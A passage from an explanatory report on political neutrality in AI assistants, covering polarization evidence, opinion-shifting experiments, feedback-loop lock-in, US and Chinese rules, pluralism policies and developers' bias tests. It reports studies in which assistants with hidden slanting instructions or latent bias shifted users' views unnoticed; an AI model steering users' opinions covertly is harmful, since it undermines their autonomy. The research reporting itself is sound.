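A third kind of evidence concerns false claims. American conservatives tend to share more links than liberals do to news sites that professional fact-checkers rate as unreliable. Many conservatives reply that the fact-checkers lean left and that they choose which claims to check. Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues addressed the first complaint in a 2024 study of Twitter users. They still found a gap when politically balanced groups of ordinary people rated the sites, and even when only Republicans did. Biased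 raters are therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference. But rating a website doesn't involve checking each article, and what people share on one platform may not match what they believe.

People's response to false claims may also depend on the topic. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* cites an experiment in which climate misinformation influenced conservatives most and had no effect on liberals. Climate policy often means more regulation, which conservatives tend to dislike, so they may have been more willing to believe that the problem was exaggerated. A false claim that suited liberals might produce the opposite result.

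A developer who wanted to correct for asymmetric polarization would therefore lean against Republicans if they relied on the evidence from Congress, but against the left if they relied on the evidence from voters' social attitudes.

In some countries, it isn't clear what counts as a side. Germany's Christian Democrats moved toward the centre under Angela Merkel, when they agreed to close the country's nuclear plants and accepted a national minimum wage, both of which parties to their left had supported. Alternative for Germany, founded in 2013 mainly to oppose euro bailouts, became a radical anti-immigration party. Whether the German right moved toward the centre or away from it depends on which party we count.

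Camps can also differ in size. The University of Cambridge notes that the United States is unusual because its left and right are roughly equal in size. If 90 people are at 3 and 10 are at 7, the midpoint between the camps is 5, but the average opinion is 3.4. An assistant that aimed for 5 would ask each of the 90 to move as far as each of the 10.

### Why an assistant should not judge whole camps

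Even if the evidence of asymmetry were clearer, an assistant that treated one party as worse would sound like an opponent to that party's supporters, because nearly every committed partisan believes the other side is worse. A chatbot that seems biased is less persuasive.

Even a proposal to weigh evidence can cause distrust. After Boykoff and Boykoff published their study, the free-market think tank CEI replied in *Journalistic Balancing Act?* that they were making "a case for censorship in favor of special interests".

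The best evidence that balance earns trust comes from *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, in which Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers to questions about 20 divisive issues, such as gun control and immigration. The table gives the average approval, on a scale from 0 to 1, for three kinds of answer.

| Answer | People on the conservative side | People on the liberal side |
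|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| One paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

People generally liked a balanced answer almost as much as one that agreed with them. But on abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 points lower for the balanced answer than for the one on their side. One participant rejected a balanced answer about school vouchers because the people on the other side "are wrong".

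Stray and colleagues chose disputes about values, so their results don't show what happens to trust when an assistant says that one side has its facts wrong. They suggest that requiring approval from both sides would also encourage accuracy. Each side would object to the other's falsehoods, but it might also object to truths that hurt its own case, so the answer both sides liked best could leave those truths out.

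An assistant can avoid much of this difficulty by judging individual claims rather than parties. If seven of the ten false claims it encounters come from one party, it should correct all ten, even though the corrections will look lopsided. It doesn't need to be more suspicious of that party's next claim, because it can check the claim. Some users will still distrust it, but it can show them the evidence for each correction, which it couldn't easily do for a general verdict on their party.

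### When a question mixes facts and values

A common proposal is that assistants should be accurate about facts and balanced about values. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) turns a version of this into a test that first sorts questions by type. An answer to a "should" question has to present the different positions without steering the user, while an answer to a question with a false premise has to correct the premise. An answer fails if it treats a well-supported claim and a poorly supported one as equivalent. Two experts who applied the standard separately reached an agreement score of 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People can therefore apply such a standard fairly consistently, although two experts can also share a bias.

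Questions that belong to both categories are harder, such as "Should the government tax carbon emissions?" Stray and colleagues class support for carbon taxes as a question of values, unlike whether the climate is changing, but part of the question is factual. In the survey Koehler used, 93 percent of the economists agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than rules such as fuel-economy standards for cars, and only 2 percent disagreed. An assistant that gave one paragraph to supporters and one to opponents could easily omit this agreement or present it as only the supporters' opinion.

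Boykoff and Boykoff also examined how newspapers covered what to do about global warming, and there they made the opposite mistake of treating immediate, mandatory action as part of the scientific consensus. By that standard, an article that gave equal space to voluntary measures was biased. The critic at Inkstain (2008) accepted that newspapers had a false-balance problem in reporting the science, but objected that what scientists have found is a separate question from what people ought to do.

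The proposal works better when an assistant applies it to each part of an answer. On the carbon tax, the assistant could state plainly that human emissions are warming the planet and that economists overwhelmingly consider a tax cheaper than fuel-economy rules. It could then explain that people disagree about how much to sacrifice for future generations and whether a country should act before its rivals do.

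Some parts are hard to divide this way because a calculation can contain a value judgement. Suppose a policy costs $30 today and prevents $100 of climate damage in 50 years. Whether the benefit exceeds the cost depends on the discount rate, the percentage by which economists reduce the value of a future benefit for each year of delay. At 1 percent, preventing the damage is worth about $61 today, which is more than the policy costs, but at 5 percent it is worth only about $9. The rate depends partly on forecasts of economic growth and partly on a moral judgement about how much the welfare of people not yet born should count. An assistant that says "the benefits exceed the costs" without giving the rate therefore takes a side on that moral question while appearing to state a fact.

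The meaning of a single word can also depend on values. Another statement in Koehler's experiment was that letting taxis charge more at busy times "raises consumer welfare". One economist who disagreed thought the policy was probably good, but objected that efficiency isn't the same as welfare and that some people would lose. The dispute was about what should count as welfare, so more data on taxi fares wouldn't have settled it.

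An accurate answer on the factual parts does not always favour one side, either. When the same panel considered whether a higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, 38 percent agreed, 36 percent disagreed and 27 percent were uncertain. A two-sided answer to that question is accurate. An assistant that confidently chose one side would mislead people, just as it would if it treated the causes of global warming as an open question.

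The proposal also assumes the assistant knows the facts. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study by Forum AI, the company behind the neutrality standard, that found at least one factual error in nearly 36 percent of four leading chatbots' answers about elections. An assistant that stops balancing a claim because it considers the matter settled should therefore show its sources, so that users who doubt the claim can check it.

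## How a widely used assistant can entrench majority or developer views

An assistant's developers may treat an open question as settled, or overlook a view that few people hold. Readers of a newspaper that makes this mistake can find the missing view elsewhere, but an assistant with a billion users may make the view rarer. The next model would then learn from people who have mostly stopped expressing it, and the surviving view would become entrenched, meaning harder to challenge, whether or not it is right.

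This could happen in four steps:

1. Some views appear more often than others in the text a model learns from.
2. Human ratings and written principles favour some of the model's possible answers over others.
3. Many users receive similar answers.
4. Users repeat what they have read, and their writing becomes both public opinion and training data.

Researchers have measured parts of each step, but the evidence that the steps form a cycle is still weak.

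### What models learn from text and ratings

Much of the text used to train models is in a few languages. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) cites small audits that found GPT-3's values closer to dominant American values than to those of other cultures. It is hard to say how much of a model's slant comes from its training text, because later training also changes its answers.

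SUN MEDIA's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026) summarises a Washington Post test of political slant on about 29 sensitive issues. GPT-5.5 leaned toward purely left-wing arguments on nearly all of them. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a left-leaning view 43 percent of the time, gave both sides 47 percent of the time, and never gave only a right-leaning view. Some one-sided answers may be accurate, so these figures don't measure error.

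At the rating step, developers usually train a reward model, a program that predicts how people would rate an answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 people to rate each of 750 answers to open-ended requests. Reward models' scores matched the average human rating less well when the raters disagreed, and when the answers were about equally good. Training could therefore favour one of two answers that people like equally, because the reward model scored it higher.

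Part of this result is unsurprising, because any imperfect predictor does worse when there is little difference to predict. Most of the requests were creative rather than political. The same process could plausibly filter out minority political views, but this experiment didn't test that.

### How similar the answers are

Jiang and colleagues also gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, and scored the similarity of the answers. In 79 percent of cases, a single model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 means practically identical. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When the researchers asked for a metaphor about time, the answers seemed to form two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

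Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same request will look somewhat alike. They found that 20 to 32 percent of pairs expressing different ideas also scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded that score two to three times as often, so the objection doesn't explain all of the similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues also counted 37 different comparisons in 750 metaphors from newer models, but 80.5 percent of the answers included a river. Neither study asked people for metaphors, and people might also write mostly about rivers.

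News summaries are closer to politics, and they don't all lean one way. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that AI summaries were less biased overall than the articles. When the summary of a neutral article was slanted, it usually leaned the same way as the outlet that published the article. This happened to 6 percent of neutral articles from left-leaning outlets and 9 percent of those from right-leaning ones. On immigration, however, the shifts were mostly to the left, with 10 percent of neutral articles shifting left and 2 percent shifting right.

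### What a slant does to readers and writers

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested whether an accurate answer can shift opinions. They asked 1,912 Americans to read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led universities to create ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia's account and others read a summary by GPT-4o. Readers then answered related questions, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

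| Version | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, ordinary summary | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, told to take a liberal view | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, told to take a conservative view | 3.36 | −0.13 |

A difference of 0.14 standard deviations is small. A randomly chosen reader of the ordinary summary would be more liberal than a randomly chosen reader of Wikipedia about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the summary had no effect. The difference was statistically significant in the whole sample but not among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately. The deliberately liberal summary moved all three groups, while the conservative one clearly moved only conservatives.

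Wikipedia is also a debatable baseline. Silent Lunch's *A Brief Example of the Problem With Wikipedia and LLMs* argues that Wikipedia has its own biases, which AI models pick up. The experiment shows that GPT-4o's accounts made readers slightly more liberal than Wikipedia's did, but it doesn't show how far either source was from neutral.

Writing assistants may have more influence, because users adopt the words as their own. Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with GPT-3, which had a hidden instruction to suggest sentences supporting one side. Afterward, 45 percent of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote alone. The favourable assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19. Even when the assistant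 contradicted their own view, only 30 percent of participants noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced.

The researchers had chosen a topic on which few people have entrenched views. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two later experiments, with 2,582 people, on more contentious questions, such as the death penalty and whether felons should vote. Attitudes moved toward the AI's side by about half a point on a five-point scale, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, and warning people about the bias made little difference. Scientific American reports that attitudes shifted even among people who used none of the suggested text.

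*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. People who write with an assistant put less effort into searching their memory for ideas and more into evaluating the assistant's suggestions. Even someone who rejects every suggestion has spent time thinking about the AI's arguments. But the researchers deliberately made these assistants strongly biased, so the experiments show how much influence a slant could have but don't measure the influence of ordinary assistants.

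### When users' writing returns to the model

Röttger and colleagues found that AI help makes writers seem more extreme and more confident. Posts written with this help can mislead readers, and a later model trained on them would learn a distorted version of public opinion.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* shows part of such a loop in the laboratory. Participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's judgement. They changed their answer about a third of the time when the AI disagreed with them and almost never when it agreed. Their own judgements became more biased as a result. People may hold political opinions more firmly than guesses about faces.

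In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) built a mathematical model of the full feedback loop between people and an AI. A group of people and one AI try to estimate the same unknown number. Each person keeps taking imprecise measurements and tells the AI what they currently believe. The AI combines these beliefs and reports the result to everyone. People treat the report as independent evidence, although it contains their own earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice.

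The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's report a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. With N − 1 people and one AI, the group becomes permanently confident in a wrong answer if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

The left side is the factor by which a belief's apparent support is multiplied each time it passes from the users to the AI and back. With 50 users and both weights at 0.1, the factor is 0.5, so the apparent support halves on each pass and new measurements correct the group's mistakes. With 200 users, the factor is 2, so the apparent support doubles on each pass and early errors soon outweigh any later evidence.

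The weights probably shrink as the group grows, so even a billion users may not pass this threshold. Qiu and colleagues point out that a poll of five million people may influence someone less than a talk with five friends. The model also omits fact-checking and anything the AI learns from sources other than its users. A wrong answer in the model may be only slightly wrong, unless many users share the same error.

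Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 users with a small language model. The simulated users repeatedly consulted an "authority" that, unknown to them, was only summarising their own views. On all four topics tested, such as whether population decline would benefit young people, the group converged near one end of the scale. Real people might change their views less readily than the simulated users did.

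Their evidence from real people comes from a year of conversations between 167,062 users and ChatGPT. The variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend did turn downward after each of three model updates, as the hypothesis predicts. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures of variety pointed to a fall after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

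Even a clear fall in topic diversity wouldn't show that users had come to agree, because a hundred people who all ask about abortion may hold very different views on it. Qiu and colleagues describe the results as preliminary.

### Whether the effects are large enough to matter

A sceptic can point out that an ordinary AI summary moved opinions by a tenth of a point, measured right after people read it. Family, friends or the next day's news could easily reverse such a small change. Rathje and colleagues also found that standard models had no effect on attitudes toward highly polarized issues.

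Mor Naaman, who worked on the writing-assistant experiments, replies in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* that swaying only 20,000 people in Pennsylvania may be enough to change an election's outcome. That may be true of a very close election, but many other things could also sway that many people, and changing someone's opinion about standardized tests isn't the same as changing their vote.

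Repeated use is a better reason for concern. The history experiment's senior author, Daniel Karell, says in AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias* that the effects "are modest but could compound" with frequent use. How much they compound depends on how quickly they fade. If each conversation moves an opinion by 0.1 points and half of the total shift fades before the next conversation, the total never exceeds 0.2 points. If only a tenth fades, the total approaches 1 point. Repeated arguments probably also become less persuasive, so the true total could be smaller.

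### Whether coherence requires agreement

A developer might defend uniform answers by arguing that a society needs coherence. "Coherence" can mean a consistent set of facts, a consistent assistant or a unified public, and each needs a different justification.

People who have to make decisions together need consistent facts, meaning facts that don't contradict one another, but they can still reach different conclusions from them. In the experiment by Shu and colleagues, every summary of the strike was accurate, yet the liberal and conservative versions moved readers in opposite directions. Claims can also be consistent but false, as in many conspiracy theories.

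An assistant is consistent if it follows the same rules for every user and every party, whether or not its users end up agreeing. For instance, if it mentions the drawbacks of policies the left supports, it should also mention the drawbacks of policies the right supports. When users ask about rent control, a consistent assistant could give all of them the best argument for each of four serious positions. It could also put the positions in random order, so that users get different answers from the same rule.

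An assistant can contradict itself if it adopts the majority view on every question in order to speak for the public as though its members all held the same views. For example, three council members might all accept that the town should repair a bridge only if the bridge is unsafe and the town can afford the work.

| | Is the bridge unsafe? | Can the town afford repairs? | Should the town repair it? |
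|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but one majority thinks the bridge is unsafe, another thinks the town can afford to repair it, and a third thinks the town shouldn't repair it. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting method that meets a few reasonable conditions can always avoid this kind of inconsistency. Developers who want a consistent assistant therefore have a reason to let it report disagreement instead of merging everyone's opinions into one. If they also want a unified public, they need a separate argument for it.

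### Government pressure

Governments can also influence which views an assistant favours. In July 2025, President Donald Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Its main rules, which Harper (2026) quotes in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, cover language models that federal agencies buy. These models must answer factual questions truthfully, acknowledge uncertainty, and be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless users ask for them or can readily see them.

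In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to put these principles into their contracts so they could end a contract if a vendor refused to correct a violation, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many agencies, then drafted a standard clause. Baker Botts' *GSA's new AI clause* explains that an early draft would have let the government test models against undisclosed benchmarks. Contractors objected that they couldn't comply. In CGP's *GSA AI Terms and Conditions Comments* (2026), an association of government suppliers pointed out that companies using someone else's model generally can't guarantee its neutrality.

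The clause that took effect in October 2026 is milder. It requires "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity, as FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports, and drops the ban on building in ideological judgements. But the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) quotes a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who worries that the phrase could mean very different things to different people. The Pentagon's own contract language, issued in October, gives contractors 15 business days to respond to a notice about a suspect answer, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*.

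There is a reasonable case for the order. Tests find a slant in leading models, nobody elected the companies that train them, and users would benefit if developers had to disclose any judgements they built in. But officials decide what counts as ideological, and the one example the order names is a cause the president opposes. A vendor that can't predict their decisions has a commercial reason to avoid whatever the current administration dislikes. The rules cover only what the government buys, but a company that sells the same model to everyone might change it for everyone. There is little public evidence on whether companies have done so.

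China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require providers of services for the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert the state. Under a 2024 technical standard for complying with these rules, developers were to reject a source of training text if more than 5 percent of it was illegal or harmful, and to check that the model refused at least 95 percent of a list of forbidden questions. The model also had to answer at least 95 percent of a list of permitted questions, so a developer couldn't comply by refusing to discuss China.

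These rules let the state influence both the text a model learns from and the answers it gives. The effects could reach other countries when companies there use Chinese models. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that American contractors must now disclose whether anyone has modified a model to meet a foreign government's requirements.

### Whether competition restores diversity

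If one assistant has a slant, people can switch to another. In the Financial Times comparison, Grok pulled users toward the centre-right and its rivals pulled them toward the centre-left. But the effect of competition depends on how people choose between assistants. Suppose two people in one camp hold positions 2 and 3 on a seven-point scale, and two people in the other camp hold positions 5 and 6. Each person moves halfway toward the position of the assistant they use.

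| | Final positions | Total variance | Gap between camps | Variance within each camp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 2, 3, 5, 6 | 2.5 | 3 | 0.25 |
| One assistant, at 4 | 3, 3.5, 4.5, 5 | 0.63 | 1.5 | 0.06 |
| Assistants at 2 and 6, one user of each in every camp | 4, 2.5, 5.5, 4 | 1.13 | 1.5 | 0.56 |
| Assistants at 2 and 6, each person picks the nearer | 2, 2.5, 5.5, 6 | 3.13 | 3.5 | 0.06 |

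When people choose an assistant for reasons unrelated to politics, such as price, competition can leave more disagreement within each camp than there was before. When they choose the assistant closest to their own view, the total variance in opinion is higher than with no assistant, but each of the two camps loses most of its internal disagreement. Qiu and colleagues raise a similar objection to personalised assistants, which they say would replace one large echo chamber with many small ones.

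People now probably choose assistants mainly for quality, price or convenience, which would limit this kind of sorting. That could change if assistants gain political reputations. SUN MEDIA reports that Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke" company after it refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. Competition would also do little to restore missing views if all the companies' models had the same gaps. Someone who consulted two assistants with different slants would hear more arguments than someone who used only one, but this takes extra effort.

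Users can also resist an assistant's influence. In the writing experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, about a quarter of the people with a biased assistant accepted none of its suggestions, and people who disagreed with it accepted fewer. The conservative history summaries had no measurable effect on liberals. But most people in the writing experiment didn't notice the slant, and in the later experiments neither ignoring the suggestions nor receiving a warning reliably protected people from being influenced.

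Asking for alternatives may work better than trying to resist an assistant's influence. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the wording of a request reliably made models' answers more varied, so a user could ask for several arguments instead of a single answer. But people are unlikely to do this when they don't know a view is missing, so it would help more if developers made the assistant offer alternatives by default.

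## Rules for an assistant that must handle disagreement

Offering several arguments by default is one rule a developer could adopt for political questions. Most proposals amount to one of five policies:

1. Midpoint: the assistant picks the facts and arguments most likely to move the user toward the centre of the opinion scale.
2. Agreement: it gives the answer that as many people as possible, in every camp, would endorse.
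3. Survey: it sets out the main positions and the best argument for each, in words their supporters would accept, and takes no side.
4. Correction: it corrects false factual claims with evidence and doesn't comment on what the user should value.
5. Dissent: it gives the strongest case for a view that few people hold, and explains what would settle the question or why nothing would.

### A refuted claim about vaccines

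Suppose a mother writes, "The MMR vaccine causes autism, so I'm waiting until my son starts school." MMR protects against measles, mumps and rubella. The fear spread after a 1998 paper about 12 children, which *The Lancet* retracted in 2010. In 2019, Anders Hviid and colleagues reported that among 657,461 Danish children, autism was no more common in those who had received the vaccine.

| Policy | What the assistant might write | Cost |
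|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | "The risk is probably small, so you could wait one year instead of four." | This is false, and her son spends a year unprotected against measles. |
| Agreement | "Every parent wants to keep their child safe, and your doctor can discuss the timing." | She still believes the claim. |
| Survey | "Some parents believe the vaccine causes autism. Medical authorities believe it doesn't." | She may conclude that experts are divided. |
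| Correction | "It doesn't. Among 657,461 Danish children, autism was no more common in those who had the vaccine." | She may feel dismissed if she knows a child who showed signs of autism soon after the injection. |
| Dissent | "Parents often notice autism at about the age when children get this vaccine, so it was reasonable to suspect a link. Comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated children could settle it, and researchers have done that. They found no link." | A hurried reader may remember only that the suspicion was reasonable. |

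The last two answers work best together, with the correction first. Under the dissent policy, the assistant also looks for a better objection than the mother's. For example, a large study might miss a harmful effect on a few susceptible children. Hviid and colleagues checked children with an autistic sibling, and the vaccine didn't raise their risk either.

### Whether abortion should be legal

A user who asks "Should abortion be legal?" hasn't made a factual claim, so under the correction policy the assistant has nothing to say. Under the agreement policy, it might write that decisions about pregnancy are hard and that women who face them deserve support, without mentioning the law.

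An assistant following the midpoint policy would probably argue for a time limit on abortion. But a 12-week limit would loosen the law in Poland and tighten it in Britain, so the middle position depends on where the user lives.

A survey answer might read: "Opponents of legal abortion mostly argue that a fetus is a human being with a right to life. Supporters mostly argue that nobody should have to continue a pregnancy against her will. Many people would allow abortion early in pregnancy and restrict it later, because they think a fetus's moral claims grow as it develops." The user still has to decide, and the assistant has chosen which positions to present as the main ones. An answer this short also leaves out arguments that could change someone's mind.

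The dissent policy would add one of those. In the United States, where most people want abortion to be legal in all or most cases, the assistant might present the philosopher Don Marquis's 1989 argument that killing is wrong because it takes away the victim's future, and that a fetus has a future like ours. This argument doesn't depend on religion or on whether a fetus is already a person. In a country where most people oppose abortion, the assistant might instead present Judith Jarvis Thomson's 1971 argument. Thomson accepted for the sake of argument that a fetus is a person, but compared pregnancy to waking up connected to a violinist who needs your kidneys for nine months. She argued that you may disconnect yourself, even though the violinist has a right to life.

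An assistant that always presented the minority's case would therefore argue opposite sides in different countries. It would also give users who already hold the minority view only their own side's best argument. For a question like this, an assistant should add both arguments to the survey.

The assistant can also explain which parts of a disagreement evidence could settle. Researchers can study when a fetus becomes able to feel pain, or how many abortions a ban prevents, but their findings can't show whether a fetus has a right to life.

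### A divided school board

Suppose a school board asks an assistant to draft a joint statement about phones. Five members want to ban them for the whole school day, and two want to ban them only in lessons.

Under the midpoint policy, the assistant might propose banning phones during lessons and short breaks but not at lunch, which no member asked for. Under the agreement policy, it might write that the board is "committed to a safe and focused learning environment", and parents wouldn't know whether to let their children take a phone to school. A survey of both positions would help the members before they vote, but it isn't a joint statement. Under the correction policy, the assistant might point out that test scores in a neighbouring district began rising a year before its phone ban. That would improve the debate, but the board would still have no statement.

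Under the dissent policy, the assistant could draft this:

> All seven members agree that phones distract students in lessons. Five members voted to ban phones for the whole school day. The ban starts in January in four of our eight schools, which we will choose by lot, and in September in the others. The two dissenting members would ban phones only in lessons. They object that nine students who use a phone to check their blood sugar, though exempt from the ban, would be the only students with phones at lunch, so everyone would learn about their condition. In June we will compare bullying reports and test scores in the two groups of schools. If the first four have done no better, the majority will reconsider phones at lunch. If they have done much better, the dissenters will reconsider the full ban, provided the nine students have somewhere private to check their blood sugar.

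The statement tells parents what the board decided and gives the majority a problem to solve. But it makes the board look less united, and parents who dislike the ban can quote the dissent against it. Eight schools are too few for a reliable comparison, so chance could determine what happens in June. The two members have to write or approve the dissent themselves, because people tend to discount an objection that nobody in the group holds.

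Courts accept similar drawbacks when they publish dissents. In 1896, John Marshall Harlan was the only US Supreme Court justice to vote against allowing racial segregation on trains. His dissent remained on record for later lawyers to use, and in 1954 the court ruled unanimously against segregation in public schools.

### Three forms of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can reflect people's differing values. An "Overton pluralistic" model covers all the reasonable positions in a single answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time. A "steerably pluralistic" model can answer from a particular perspective on request, such as a Catholic or libertarian one. A "distributionally pluralistic" model gives each answer about as often as people in a given population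 would. If 60 percent of a country's people want abortion to be legal, about 60 of 100 answers will be in favor of legal abortion.

Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating a survey, but it would give a single user one opinion chosen at random. Sorensen and colleagues found evidence that the usual training with human ratings makes models less pluralistic in this sense.

The survey policy is a form of Overton pluralism, and its main difficulty is deciding which positions are reasonable. An assistant that took its list from respectable opinion in 1835 might have left out the immediate abolition of slavery. The dissent policy could partly make up for this, because the assistant would look for a good argument outside the usual list. Steerable pluralism lets users find such arguments themselves, but it also lets them ask only for their own side.

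### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec combines the first two forms of pluralism by having the model survey perspectives by default and present a single one on request. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi quotes an example from the October 2026 revision. A user who once told the model "I'm a committed Democrat" asks about a Supreme Court decision that limits how far judges defer to federal agencies. The model should report that supporters think the decision restores the courts' responsibility and that critics expect it to weaken expert regulation, without silently slanting the answer against the court's conservative majority.

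thezvi objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. That seems true of this one. Few people would defend the slanted answer, and the example doesn't cover a dispute in which one side's main argument rests on a false claim.

The revised document also warns against models privately deciding what someone "really" wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that they could regret it, but it must not treat its prediction as the user's decision. An assistant could offer the calmer drafts described earlier, but it couldn't substitute one without asking. A hidden midpoint policy would be even harder to justify. In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI commits not to let anyone use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation or to undermine human autonomy, and thezvi reports that the revision left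 these commitments unchanged.

Anthropic's rules mostly combine the survey and correction policies. Under its constitution, Claude may discuss the general arguments about abortion but should by default show "professional reticence" about its own opinion. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) adds that Claude should stay factually accurate, represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and make the best case for most viewpoints if a user asks. However, one character trait Anthropic has used in training is the view that it isn't Claude's place "to push humans to challenge their perspectives". Claude could still present a minority argument, but the trait would discourage it from urging one on a user who hadn't asked.

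Both companies let businesses that build products on their models change these defaults. Anthropic says these businesses can configure Claude to reflect their own values, within its usage policy. A campaign group's chatbot could therefore run on the same model as the Claude app but follow a different political policy.

### How the bias tests score an answer

Anthropic's test pairs requests from opposing political viewpoints, such as one for an essay defending Democratic healthcare policy and one for an essay defending the Republican alternative. A model gets a lower even-handedness score if it writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. In November 2025, Anthropic ran 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader. The even-handedness scores were 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet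 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4.

A model that flattered conservatives and liberals equally could score well on this measure, because the measure compares how the model treats the two sides. Anthropic separately counted how often answers acknowledged opposing arguments. Opus 4.1 did so in 46 percent of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 35 percent. Omitting opposing arguments isn't necessarily a fault, since someone who asks for a persuasive essay may not want objections in it. But a high score for even-handedness doesn't mean that each user hears both sides.

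The test could also penalize accuracy. Graders look for similarly strong evidence in the two answers, but when the evidence favours one side, accurate answers will differ in the strength of their evidence.

OpenAI's test would be more likely to catch a model that flatters both sides equally, because it grades each answer separately for bias. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing to answer without a good reason. On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, the worst scores for two older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. The GPT-5 models scored about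 30 percent lower. Charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most responses have nothing to do with politics, so the share of political responses that show bias could be much higher. If one response in 1,000 were political, that share could be almost a tenth. The main test left out answers that use web search, which people often need for questions about current politics.

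Newer tests cover more rules in less detail. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models with 596 prompts covering 225 parts of the Model Spec, an average of fewer than three prompts per part. GPT-5.4 Thinking complied 87 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for GPT-4o. Most prompts were simple everyday requests, and they ran the test before the October revision. In its 2026 report on Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says the model performs similarly to earlier ones on prompts about bias and integrity.

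AI models graded all of the tests with published scores. In Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed about even-handedness 92 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for human graders in a similar test. But two models can agree because they miss the same problems, and they don't always apply the same standard. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

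None of these tests measures how the answers affect readers. An assistant's answers could treat both sides equally and still persuade one side's supporters more than the other's. Anthropic's test also uses one short prompt at a time, so it would not detect the tilt that the Princeton researchers found when ChatGPT could draw on earlier conversations.

The tests also don't measure effects on a population. If 1,000 parents asked about phone bans and all received the same four arguments, graders would probably rate every answer highly, even if nobody at the school board meeting then mentioned the students who use their phones to check their blood sugar.

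### Whether users want to be challenged

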